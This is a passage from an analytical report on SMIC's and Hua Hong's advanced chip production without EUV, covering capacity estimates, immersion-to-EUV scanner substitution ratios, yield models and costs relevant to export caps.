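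Their N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Cells would no longer need room for power rails among their signal wires, so cell height could fall to 170 nm and density could rise to 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre, level with the high-performance version of Intel's 18A. The finest wires could become slightly coarser, at about 34 nm, but SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on the back with those on the front, which would be expensive.

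These densities are calculated from the geometry of the cells and do not show whether SMIC could make those cells in quantity. Earlier forecasts both underestimated and overestimated SMIC. In 2022 SemiAnalysis thought SMIC probably could not get past 7nm without EUV. A year later Patel and colleagues expected N+3 to be a true 5nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre by 2025 or 2026. N+3 arrived on time, but with 113.4 million.

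Huawei's latest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, gets its improvement from stacking two pieces of silicon, bonded face to face. It went on sale in autumn 2026. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the upper piece, with most of the computing circuits, was made on SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one, with the cache, on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Stacking shortens the wires, which saves time and power, but it does not reduce the lithography needed, because each chip now uses area on two wafers. In its roadmap, Huawei promises 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, but Ahmad and Wagner point out that this figure counts the transistors in every layer of the stack.

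### How many wafers a month?

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues made an early estimate in 2023 by counting scanners. They had heard that SMIC's first 7nm factory would have 15 advanced immersion scanners by mid-2024. They assumed 60 exposures per wafer and 165 wafers an hour, half of what ASML advertises, and thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month. Those assumptions give almost exactly 30,000 if the scanners never stop, and about 27,000 if they run 90 percent of the time. But 60 exposures was a deliberately high count, since only about 40 of the layers were critical and older machines could print some of the rest. Rumours in China put the factory's capacity at 50,000 wafers a month.

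Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The estimate, which they called conservative, excludes the factories that Huawei is building for itself.

Nikkei's sources gave a very different estimate in February 2026, putting China's total output of "relatively advanced" chips at under 20,000 wafers, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Some of the sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. TrendForce does not give the period these figures cover, but the industry normally counts wafers by the month.

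Part of the gap may arise because the SemiAnalysis figure measures capacity and Nikkei's measures output, and a new factory needs several quarters to bring its output up to capacity. But Nikkei's figure covers every Chinese chipmaker, so it should be the larger of the two. SMIC also doesn't appear to have lines standing idle for lack of orders. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Either much of the equipment behind SemiAnalysis's 45,000 could not yet produce sellable wafers, or the estimate was too high. Nikkei's figure looks closer to actual production at the start of 2026, while the SemiAnalysis figure is a better guide to how far production could rise without many new scanners.

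SMIC reports its capacity only as a total for all its processes. In the second quarter of 2026, that total was about 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to AnySilicon, an industry website. Advanced chips are made on 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so the total is equivalent to about 488,000 12-inch wafers a month. If 60,000 of those were for advanced chips, they would make up about an eighth of SMIC's capacity.

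SMIC also added 8,000 12-inch wafers a month of capacity that quarter, a pace that would add 32,000 in a year. The growth that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast for 2026 would take up about half of that. Meeting Nikkei's target would require adding at least 40,000 a year, more than SMIC's entire expansion, so other companies would have to add much of the capacity. Chinese planners may be aiming higher. Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm class logic chips* quotes UBS, the Swiss bank, as hearing of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027.

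Immersion scanners can support production on this scale. Patel and colleagues noted that TSMC ramped its first 7nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month with an early version of a scanner that ASML could still sell to China in 2023. The forecasts differ most in how fast China will reach this scale. Capacity grows by a third each year in the SemiAnalysis forecast, whereas Nikkei's target requires output to more than double each year even if China takes the full two years. A cap meant only to slow AI could ignore immersion scanners for much longer if growth follows the SemiAnalysis forecast.

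### The process spreads to Hua Hong

SMIC may soon lose its monopoly on 7nm production in China. In March 2026 Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, was preparing a 7nm process at the Shanghai plant of its subsidiary Huali. According to The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*, Huali plans to start with several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, with help from Huawei and from SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. These accounts are compatible, since Hua Hong would still have to make a licensed process work on its own machines. But they all describe plans, and a teardown of a Huali chip would be much stronger evidence.

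TrendForce (2026) reported in April that the US Commerce Department had responded to the plans with letters intended to block equipment shipments to Huali, and that Huawei meant to move some of its AI chip production to Huali. The plant is Fab 6, which Huali's website lists as a 28nm and 22nm factory, so a register that sorted factories by declared process would have classed it as mature. Most of the deposition, etching and measuring machines for a 7nm line also suit a 28nm one, and in 2023 Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of buying such machines for 28nm and using them for 7nm. Several smaller companies linked to Huawei are also preparing advanced lines in southern China, including PengXinWei, which runs pilot production for Huawei, and Dongguan Guangmao, which is aiming for chips more advanced than 10nm.

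## How many immersion scanners do the work of one EUV scanner?

SMIC makes up for its lack of EUV scanners with extra passes through immersion scanners, so it needs more machines for the same output. It typically takes two or three immersion scanners to print a single fine layer at the same rate as one EUV scanner. The gap is smaller across a whole wafer because most layers don't need EUV. A 5nm-class factory without EUV needs about one and a half times as many scanners in total as one with EUV. The gap widens again per unit of AI compute, because chips made without EUV are slower and more of them fail.

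Few analysts have published a substitution ratio. The American Enterprise Institute gives a ratio per wafer, and Chen has calculated a break-even point per layer. Otherwise, the ratio has to be calculated from machine specifications and estimates of how many masks each process uses.

### Matching one layer

Suppose an EUV scanner prints a layer in one exposure and an immersion scanner needs *m* exposures for the same layer. The EUV scanner handles *E* wafers an hour while it is running, and it runs for a fraction *u*(E) of the time. An immersion scanner handles *D* wafers an hour and runs for a fraction *u*(D) of the time. To keep up, the immersion scanners must together make *m* × *E* × *u*(E) exposures an hour, and each of them makes *D* × *u*(D). The number of immersion scanners is therefore:

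N = m × (E × u(E)) / (D × u(D))

About 2.3 immersion scanners (4 × 160 / 275) do the work of one EUV scanner if a layer needs four immersion exposures in place of one EUV exposure and both types of scanner have equal uptime. The EUV speed of 160 wafers an hour is that of ASML's NXE:3600D. The immersion speed of 275 wafers an hour is that of the NXT:1980Di, which ASML began shipping in 2015, according to Electronic Design's *ASML ships new immersion lithography platform* (2015).

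Both types have since become faster. The newer NXE:3800E EUV scanner reached its full rated speed of 220 wafers an hour in 2025, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, although chief executive Christophe Fouquet gives the speed as 230 in the same report. At 220 wafers an hour, N rises to 3.2 against the older immersion scanner. But ASML rates its newer NXT:1980Fi immersion scanner at 330 wafers an hour, and comparing the two newer machines gives an N of 2.7.

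N is proportional to *m*, so an error in the number of exposures causes the same percentage error in N. Going from three exposures to four raises N by a third, about as much as replacing the older EUV scanner with the newer one does.

### How many exposures does EUV save?

One EUV exposure replaces three or more optical exposures, according to Jones's 2018 presentation *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Jones, whose firm IC Knowledge models chipmaking costs, also gave layer counts for three processes, which show how the number of exposures replaced varies.

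The first process, at 7nm, used EUV only for contacts and vias. Without EUV, each of those layers took three rounds of printing and etching, so five EUV exposures replaced 15 optical ones. The second process also used EUV for the finest wires, and nine EUV exposures replaced 23 optical ones, or about 2.6 each, slightly below Jones's rule of thumb. The third process, at 5nm, would need 111 masks without EUV and 70 with it, of which 11 or 12 would be EUV masks. If 12 are EUV masks, 58 optical masks remain, so 12 EUV exposures replace 53 optical ones, or 4.4 each.

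These forecasts were all made before any chipmaker had EUV in volume production. Other estimates fall in roughly the same range. Chen estimated in *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day*, a forum discussion from about 2020, that Samsung's 7nm process needed 63 masks with EUV and would have needed 90 without it. If Samsung used EUV on nine layers, each EUV exposure saved three masks and so replaced four. Jones estimated that the same nine layers saved only 14 masks in total, about half of Chen's 27. Neither had a mask list from Samsung, so their disagreement is a fair measure of how uncertain *m* is.

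A more recent comparison covers only the lower part of the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, a 7nm process without EUV needs about 19 multipatterning masks up to the second metal layer, compared with about 10 for TSMC's N7+. If those 10 include the four EUV layers of N7+, each EUV exposure replaced 3.25 immersion exposures (13 in total). If they don't, each replaced 2.25 (nine in total).

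A reasonable value for *m* is therefore about three at 7nm and a little over four at 5nm. The value for a single layer can be well outside that range. For wires at a 40 nm pitch, three immersion exposures replace two EUV ones, so *m* is 1.5. At a 32 nm pitch, it can reach four.

### Rated speed and real speed

An EUV scanner's speed depends on the dose, the light energy that each unit area of photoresist receives. A higher dose reduces random variation in the pattern but takes longer. Van Gerven reports that ASML's ratings of 160 and 220 wafers an hour both assume a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre.

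A higher dose slows the scanner. For an older model, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* lists 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules and 135 at 30, or about 21 and 27 seconds per wafer. If the time per wafer keeps rising at the same rate, each wafer would take 43 seconds at 60 millijoules, and the scanner would process only about 83 an hour.

Chipmakers may well need doses that high. In 2018, lithographers told Jones to expect about 30 millijoules at 7nm and about 70 at 5nm, though Jones thought better photoresists had to bring the second figure below 50. Pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off the mask, also absorb some of the light. Jones estimated that a scanner with a pellicle and a second protective membrane, using the films then available, would run at about 60 percent of its normal speed. Light sources and films have improved since, but these estimates make Patel's assumption of 75 wafers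 an hour look less pessimistic. At that speed, one EUV scanner does the work of only 1.1 immersion scanners that need four exposures and run at 275 wafers an hour.

Immersion scanners used to have higher uptime than EUV scanners, but the difference has probably shrunk. EUV uptime was about 75 percent in 2019, or 85 percent for customers who put off ASML's upgrades, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TWINSCAN Machine Uptime*. In 2023, Chen cited reports of more than 90 percent. ASML's targets for its much newer High-NA machines are 90 percent by the end of 2026 and 93 percent in the longer term, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end*.

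ASML says its latest immersion scanners have run more than 6,000 wafers in a day. That averages more than 250 an hour over 24 hours, including any stops. Those numbers are for a good day, so typical output must be lower.

Factory records give a much lower ratio than the specifications. Chen estimated that in 2020 an immersion scanner actually processed 4,000 to 6,000 wafers a day and an EUV scanner 1,000 to 1,500. The immersion scanner was therefore about four times as fast, and a chipmaker broke even at four immersion passes per EUV pass. EUV output had not improved two years later. Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, divided the wafers that ASML reported by the number of scanners in the field and found an average of 904 wafers a day in late 2022, less than 40 an hour. With *m* at four and immersion output at 5,000 wafers a day, N is 0.7, so an EUV scanner would do less work than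 one immersion scanner.

That number is a poor guide for a cap. Chen's possible explanations for the low output included very high doses, but also that many scanners stood idle or were doing research. Idle time depends on how many wafers customers order. Under a cap, chipmakers would have a strong incentive to use each permitted EUV scanner as fully as possible, so N would rise back towards its value at rated speed. High doses would still keep N lower on the most demanding layers.

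Immersion scanners also run slower than their rated speeds. In their 2023 estimate of SMIC's capacity, Patel, Ahmad and Xie assumed half the advertised speed. If both types of scanner run at half speed, the number of immersion scanners needed to match one EUV scanner doesn't change, so anyone who lowers the speed of one type to reflect real conditions has to lower the other's too.

| Case | Immersion exposures per EUV exposure | EUV wafers per hour | Immersion wafers per hour | N |
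|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scanners | 4 | 160 | 275 | 2.3 |
| Older scanners, with EUV uptime of 75% and immersion uptime of 90% | 4 | 160 | 275 | 1.9 |
| Newer EUV scanner only | 4 | 220 | 275 | 3.2 |
| Newer scanners of both types | 4 | 220 | 330 | 2.7 |
| The same, with three exposures | 3 | 220 | 330 | 2.0 |
| The same, for wires at a 40 nm pitch | 1.5 | 220 | 330 | 1.0 |
| EUV at Patel's assumed speed | 4 | 75 | 275 | 1.1 |
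| Immersion scanner at 100 wafers per hour | 4 | 220 | 100 | 8.8 |

The last row is relevant to China's own immersion scanners. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, estimates that a scanner must handle about 100 wafers an hour to be commercially viable and that any working Chinese machine probably manages only a handful. At five an hour, N would be 176. The Chinese speed is an informed guess, since Chinese sources don't publish speeds. On that estimate, a register that counted a Chinese prototype and an ASML scanner as one machine each would badly overstate what the prototype could do.

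The ratio also changes as ASML improves its machines. In 2018, Jones used a baseline of 125 wafers an hour for EUV. With *m* at four and immersion at 275 wafers an hour, that gives an N of 1.8, compared with 2.7 for the newest pair. Chipmakers can also get some of these improvements on machines they already own. In 2025 ASML upgraded NXE:3800E scanners in customers' factories to the full 220 wafers an hour, and it says that any scanner in its NXT immersion series can be upgraded to the latest technology. A limit on exposures, or on machines weighted by speed, would therefore prevent the gradual rise in capacity that a limit on the number of machines would allow.

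If 2.7 immersion scanners do the work of one EUV scanner, the 131 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2025 could print about as many fine layers as 49 EUV scanners. ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners that year. In practice, immersion scanners spend most of their time on other layers and other kinds of chip. But Tom's Hardware reports that ASML plans to expand its immersion capacity by 30 percent in 2027, which would increase the supply.

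### Matching a whole wafer

A factory that gives up EUV needs extra scanners only for the layers that EUV printed, so the total number of scanners it needs rises by much less than a factor of N.

Jones's figures for 5nm allow a rough calculation for a factory that starts 45,000 wafers a month. The calculation assumes that every scanner runs 90 percent of the time, and that EUV scanners handle 220 wafers an hour and all DUV scanners, including dry ones, handle 275. An EUV scanner then makes about 145,000 exposures a month and a DUV scanner about 181,000.

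| 5nm-class factory, 45,000 wafers a month | With EUV | Without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| DUV exposures per wafer | 58 | 111 |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 12 | 0 |
| DUV scanners | 14.4 | 27.6 |
| EUV scanners | 3.7 | 0 |
| All scanners | 18.2 | 27.6 |

The factory needs 13.2 more DUV scanners to replace 3.7 EUV scanners, or about 3.5 for each one, but its whole fleet grows by only about half. Jones's first 7nm process uses 83 masks without EUV and 73 with it, so the same calculation gives an increase of only about 12 percent. EUV therefore saves relatively little scanner time at 7nm, which helps explain why SMIC could reach that node so easily with the machines it had.

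The American Enterprise Institute's April 2026 report gives a higher estimate, with Chinese factories using one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with ASML's best EUV machines. The institute reasons that a 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that a factory without EUV must double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones.

By that reasoning, doubling 12 of 80 steps adds 12 exposures and quadrupling them adds 36, so the total for the whole wafer rises by 15 to 45 percent, which is less than the 50 percent implied by a ratio of one and a half. Even this range may be too high, because 80 steps is about what a 7nm process needs without EUV. Jones put the mask count for such a process in the mid-80s, with multipatterning already included.

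The estimate of one and a half to two immersion scanners per EUV scanner makes more sense for the critical layers alone. At 160 wafers an hour for EUV and 275 for immersion, it corresponds to between 2.6 and 3.4 immersion exposures for each EUV exposure, which is close to Jones's figure. Applied to those layers, the estimate also agrees with the per-layer calculation for older scanners. For the whole wafer, it is too high for 7nm, but its lower end is about right for 5nm.

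### From scanners to wafers

The American Enterprise Institute also estimated how many wafers China's scanners could produce. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of sales, so they probably acquired about 90. Most were from the NXT:1980Fi series, which the institute rates at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. It calculates that each machine can make at most 2.4 million passes a year and concludes that 90 machines could sustain "several million" 7nm-class wafer starts.

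The ceiling is 275 wafers an hour multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, with no downtime. Ninety machines at that rate would make 216 million passes a year. The institute doesn't say how many passes it allows per wafer, but at the 60 that Patel, Ahmad and Xie assumed for SMIC, the machines could process 3.6 million wafers a year, or 300,000 a month. One year's purchases would therefore support nearly seven times the 45,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025, not counting scanners bought in other years.

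Slower operation explains part of the gap. At 165 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, a scanner makes 1.3 million passes a year instead of 2.4 million. The 90 machines could then support about 163,000 wafers a month, still more than three times SMIC's estimated capacity.

Who owns the scanners and what they make probably explains most of the rest. On the same assumptions, 45,000 wafers a month would occupy only 25 scanners, but the 90 machines went to buyers all over China, including factories that make 28nm chips and memory. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the main working memory of computers), should reach about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It has no EUV, so it also relies on immersion multipatterning. If each of its wafers took 10 immersion exposures, an invented but modest number, CXMT alone would occupy 32 scanners.

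A factory also needs many machines besides scanners. Between exposures, a wafer may go through dozens of steps, including deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, as SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved* describes. Splitting a layer into two exposures also doubles much of that work. Each scanner needs a matching coater track, the machine that applies and develops the photoresist, and Tokyo Electron of Japan has about 90 percent of that market. A chipmaker with spare scanners but too few etching machines or tracks can't start more wafers.

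Other estimates of wafers per scanner are lower than the institute's. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC alone had more than 100 DUV scanners, which could support well over 100,000 7nm wafers a month if SMIC moved them all to that work. This is roughly 1,000 wafers a month per scanner, compared with 2,000 in the estimate by Patel, Ahmad and Xie and about 3,300 implied by the institute's ceiling. SemiAnalysis counted all DUV scanners, so some were presumably dry machines that could not print the finest layers.

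Even the lowest of these figures implies that Chinese factories already own enough scanners to make far more 7nm-class chips than they do. The institute's figure of several million wafers is useful as an upper limit rather than a forecast. It is the most China could produce if it prioritized AI chips over everything else and had the other equipment. A cap only on new sales of immersion scanners would leave that capacity in place.

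### Why more scanners eventually stop helping

At finer nodes, a factory without EUV falls further behind because more layers are too fine for a single immersion exposure and each of those layers needs more cuts. According to SemiWiki, a set of lines needs two cut masks when the metal pitch is between a quarter and half of the resolution limit. Self-aligned cutting has two sets of lines, so a layer can need four cut masks, plus one or two exposures for the lines themselves. This fits the maximum of six masks in the Shanghai group's 5nm design. If EUV could print such a layer in one exposure, N would be 4.0 with the newest scanners.

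Process and layout choices can limit the number of exposures a layer needs. A SemiWiki forum post suggests that SMIC could keep to four exposures on the finest layers of N+3, the same as on N+2, by etching lines of different materials separately. In *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, Chen describes a patented method that might need only three masks at a 28 nm pitch if designers keep the line breaks well apart. Chen also writes, in *Exploring Grid-Assisted Multipatterning Scenarios for 10A-14A Nodes*, that more multipatterning need not sharply increase the number of masks, but that avoiding the increase requires harder etching or a more restricted layout.

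EUV also loses some of its advantage when it needs multipatterning. At a 24 nm pitch, immersion takes up to five exposures and EUV at least two, so *m* is at most 2.5. SemiAnalysis reports that a single High-NA exposure replaced three standard EUV exposures on one metal layer planned for Intel's 14A process. ASML rates its latest High-NA scanner at 175 wafers an hour. By the same formula, one High-NA scanner does the work of 3 × 175 / 220, or about 2.4, standard EUV scanners on that layer.

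The number of exposures alone would therefore slow immersion but never make it impossible. Immersion scanners stop being a substitute for EUV when they are not accurate enough, because adding scanners does not improve accuracy.

The blocks in imec's 32 nm metal layer had a tolerance of 8 nm, a quarter of the pitch, and a local variation of about 6 nm. The 1980Fi has a matched overlay (the alignment error when different machines print the two layers) of 2.5 nm. If the two errors are independent, they combine to 6.5 nm, which is within the tolerance. At a 24 nm pitch, the tolerance shrinks to 6 nm, and the same combined error exceeds it. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives a matched overlay of 1.3 nm for that scanner, which would reduce the combined error only to 6.1 nm. To meet the 6 nm tolerance, a chipmaker would have to reduce the local variation or use self-aligned cuts, which need more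 masks.

These figures also show why a count based on speed can mislead. The 1980Fi is faster than the scanners ASML sells for the most critical layers, so it scores best in the formula for N, but its overlay is worse. A chipmaker can partly compensate by sending each wafer back to the same machine, and to the same one of its two wafer tables, for every critical exposure. ASML's 1980Di achieved an overlay of 1.2 nm this way, according to Electronic Design. But wafers then have to wait for their assigned machine even when another is free, which slows production somewhat.

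Insufficient accuracy makes more chips fail, so to match an EUV scanner in working chips, N must be multiplied by the EUV yield and divided by the immersion yield. Jones's 5nm process needs 41 more masks without EUV. If, for illustration, each extra mask spoils 1 percent of the chips, about 66 percent survive the extra steps, and the chipmaker needs about 1.5N immersion scanners to match one EUV scanner. If each spoils 3 percent, only 29 percent survive, and the chipmaker needs about 3.5N. The number of scanners needed grows without limit as the immersion yield approaches zero.

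Geometry limits immersion with quadruple patterning to a pitch of 19 nm or coarser, and adding more scanners would not change that. A finer pitch would need another round of spacers or some other way to divide the lines, along with still tighter cuts.

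## What does working without EUV cost in yield, money and time?

Low yield raises both the number of scanners a chipmaker needs and the cost of each working chip. Published estimates suggest that a 5nm-class wafer made without EUV costs up to 50% more and takes about two months longer to finish. The loss in yield can be much larger, especially for big AI chips, most of which may fail. All of these numbers are uncertain because SMIC has never disclosed its yield at 7nm or below, according to Asia Times.

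### Where the estimates come from

The most widely repeated claim is that SMIC's 5nm chips cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's. It appears to come from a February 2024 Financial Times article, *China on cusp of next-generation chip production despite US curbs*, which cited three people close to Chinese chip companies. They said SMIC had to charge 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for products from both its 5nm and 7nm processes. The figure is for prices, which can differ a lot from costs. SMIC also had no 5nm-class chip on the market at the time, so the 5nm price was presumably a quote or a plan.

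Later versions dropped these details. In March 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* said that SMIC's 5nm wafers could cost up to 50 percent more than TSMC's. TrendForce took this figure from the technology site Wccftech, which got it from an online tipster, who had found it in data from the broker Kiwoom Securities. In 2026, the American Enterprise Institute described SMIC's 5nm process as 40 to 50 percent more expensive than TSMC's. The figures are so similar that the later reports probably repeat the first one.

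The same thing happened to the yield figure in the Financial Times article, which put SMIC's yield at less than a third of TSMC's without naming a process. Asia Times applied the figure to 7nm, and the 2025 version applied it to 5nm. *Huawei reportedly set to produce 5nm smartphone chips* (2024) questioned the article from the start, suggesting that its unnamed sources might have an interest in how capable Chinese chipmaking appeared.

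LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, who relied partly on conversations with suppliers. In 2025 Sankar put SMIC's 7nm yield at 60 to 70 percent, up from less than 40 percent in late 2023. He believed that a "5.5nm" process, presumably N+3, was still on a pilot line with a yield below 20 percent. LaPedus also quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who used assumptions to estimate yields for three Huawei chips of different sizes.

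The remaining estimates are for AI chips made at 7nm. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40 percent. Saleem's *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units Of Its Ascend 910 Series* attributes the frequently quoted figure of about 30 percent for that series to Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho. The lowest figure, 20 percent, is for two chips from Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* attributes it to Bloomberg.

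| Process | Chip | Yield | Period | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm | Probably phone processors | Under 40% | Late 2023 | TD Cowen |
| 7nm | Probably phone processors | 60–70% | 2025 | TD Cowen |
| 7nm | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Early 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| 7nm | Ascend 910 series | About 30% | 2025 | Mizuho |
| 7nm | Cambricon 590 and 690 | About 20% | Late 2025 | Bloomberg |
| 7nm | Phone processor to large AI chip | 46% to 25% | 2025 | Wang's model |
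| 7nm | Not stated | 50% | Early 2024 | Unnamed engineers |
| 5nm | Phone processor to large AI chip | 36% to 15% | 2025 | Wang's model |
| 5nm | Not stated | 30–40% | Early 2024 | Unnamed engineers |
| "5.5nm" | Not stated (pilot line) | Under 20% | 2025 | TD Cowen |

Reports from 2026 add little. The American Enterprise Institute gives 5nm yields "as low as 20 percent", similar to TD Cowen's figure for the pilot line. *Cambricon's Q1 revenue hits $423 million* (Tom's Hardware) repeats about 20 percent for SMIC's 7nm-class process. *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* (Tom's Hardware) reported that TechInsights expected N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because of its tight metal pitch, but that prediction did not include a number.

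### Why large chips suffer most

Yields of 20 percent and 70 percent on the same process look contradictory, but both can be right if the chips differ in size. The simplest model of yield is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here A is the area of a die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. In this model, defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, so yield falls exponentially as die area increases.

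Huawei's AI chips show how much die size matters. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². If D is 0.2 defects per cm², a 665 mm² die has 1.33 defects on average, and exp(−1.33), or about 26 percent, of the dies work. A 400 mm² die has 0.8 defects on average, and about 45 percent work.

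A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies, ignoring edge losses. About 28 would work, enough for 14 chips. The same wafer has room for 177 of the smaller dies, and about 79 would work, enough for almost 40 chips. Part of that gain comes from using less silicon per chip, but the total area of working silicon also rises by 70 percent.

Splitting a chip into two dies helps only if the factory can test them before joining them. If Huawei paired untested dies, both would have to work, and the yield would be 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 percent. A single 800 mm² die would have the same yield. Packaging can also fail, and each failure wastes good dies and expensive memory.

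Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose process was more mature, but Huawei expects to depend much more on SMIC for the 950. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. At an illustrative defect density of 0.1 for TSMC, about 51 percent of the large dies would have worked.

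We can also use the model to check the published estimates against each other. Huawei's 2025 phone processor measured about 140 mm². If TD Cowen's yield estimate of 60 to 70 percent refers to that chip, the defect density D was between 0.25 and 0.36 per cm². At that density, a 665 mm² die would yield 9 to 18 percent, and a 400 mm² die 23 to 36 percent. Cambricon's 20 percent yield would fit a die of roughly 440 to 630 mm², which is plausible for a large AI chip.

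The 40 percent yield reported for the 910C implies a D of 0.14 for a 665 mm² die, about half what the phone chips suggest. The reported yield may include dies from TSMC. Huawei might also sell dies with some faulty cores switched off, which the model would count as failures. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about SMIC's own yield on large dies.

Wang's estimates also differ from the simple model for large chips. A 46 percent yield for a 140 mm² phone processor implies a D of 0.55, at which a 665 mm² die would yield under 3 percent, but Wang estimates 25 percent for a large AI chip. Wang may have assumed smaller dies, or included losses that don't depend on die size, such as a misaligned exposure that ruins a whole wafer. Multipatterning makes such losses more likely, and smaller dies would not prevent them.

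The evidence on N+3 conflicts. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes that the process will not be viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger than phone chips and will yield poorly. But Epoch AI reports that Huawei uses N+3 for the 950 and had one version in mass production in early 2026. If the pilot line's yield of under 20 percent was for a phone-sized chip, fewer than 1 percent of 400 mm² dies would have worked. Mass production at that yield would have been close to impossible, so either yields improved greatly after the pilot stage or the pilot figure was for a larger chip.

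### A day and a half for every mask

Jones estimated in 2018 that each exposure adds about a day and a half to the time a wafer spends in the factory. At 275 wafers an hour, the scanner takes only about 13 seconds per wafer. The rest of the time is spent on the steps between exposures and on waiting for machines.

At this rate, Jones's mask counts for 5nm imply about 167 days for an all-immersion process with 111 masks and 105 days for a process with EUV and 70 masks, a difference of two months. At 7nm, EUV on the contacts and vias saves only ten masks, or about 15 days.

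A longer cycle delays output but does not reduce it permanently. Once the first wafers emerge, a factory that starts 45,000 wafers a month also finishes 45,000 a month, provided it has enough machines. But it has more money tied up in unfinished wafers, because at 5nm it holds about 246,000 of them without EUV, compared with 155,000 with EUV.

The delay does more damage while engineers are still improving the process. If they change one of the first steps, they may have to wait five and a half months to see the effect on finished chips. They can complete about two such rounds a year without EUV, compared with three and a half with it. Learning slows by less than this difference because factories run many experiments at once and test short sequences of steps separately. But some faults show up only in finished chips, so engineers can't find them sooner.

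The delay would also give inspectors time to respond to a violation, if they could see it at the start. A factory that broke a ban by switching from phone chips to AI chips would take about four months to produce its first wafer of AI chips on an 83-mask 7nm process.

### Where the money goes

The best public cost comparison is still imec's 2017 forecast for a chip with a 32 nm metal layer, made before any chipmaker had used EUV in volume production. Imec expected that using EUV for the blocks and vias would save 20 percent of the all-immersion wafer cost, and that printing the whole metal layer in one EUV exposure would save another 3 percent. The all-immersion wafer would therefore cost 25 to 30 percent more than the versions with EUV.

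An article on SemiWiki reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Using cost estimates from 2021, it finds that two rounds of immersion printing and etching are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and that four rounds are cheaper than EUV double patterning. It also cites an estimate that immersion double patterning uses half as much energy as a single EUV exposure, and that four rounds use slightly less than that single exposure.

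The disagreement is mainly over how many exposures EUV needs. imec thought one exposure could print the entire layer, though it expected difficulties with the pattern's accuracy. SemiWiki assumes that EUV needs a separate cut at a 40 nm pitch and double patterning at finer pitches. If EUV needs two exposures instead of one, it loses much of its cost advantage. Jones did not expect EUV to save money at first, and thought chipmakers were adopting it for shorter cycle times and more accurate patterns.

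Scanners account for little of the difference. The American Enterprise Institute values the roughly 90 immersion scanners that China bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $55 million to $80 million each. The 45,000-wafer factory in the earlier calculation needed 13.2 extra DUV scanners to replace 3.7 EUV scanners. At those prices, the extra DUV scanners would cost between $0.7 billion and just over $1 billion, compared with about $0.7 billion for the EUV scanners.

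Masks make little difference to the total either, unless EUV masks are very expensive. If an EUV mask costs four times as much as any other mask, a 5nm set with 12 EUV masks costs as much as 106 immersion masks, and the all-immersion set has 111. At six times the price, the EUV set costs as much as 130 immersion masks, which is more than the all-immersion set. Jones noted that a 5nm chip needs a long production run, more than 10,000 exposures per mask, to spread the cost of either set. A Chinese designer with a small order would therefore pay much more per chip.

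The remaining costs, for deposition, etching and materials, rise with each spacer round and cut. Jones expected EUV to reduce the number of deposition and etch steps and lower spending on materials, including lithography materials.

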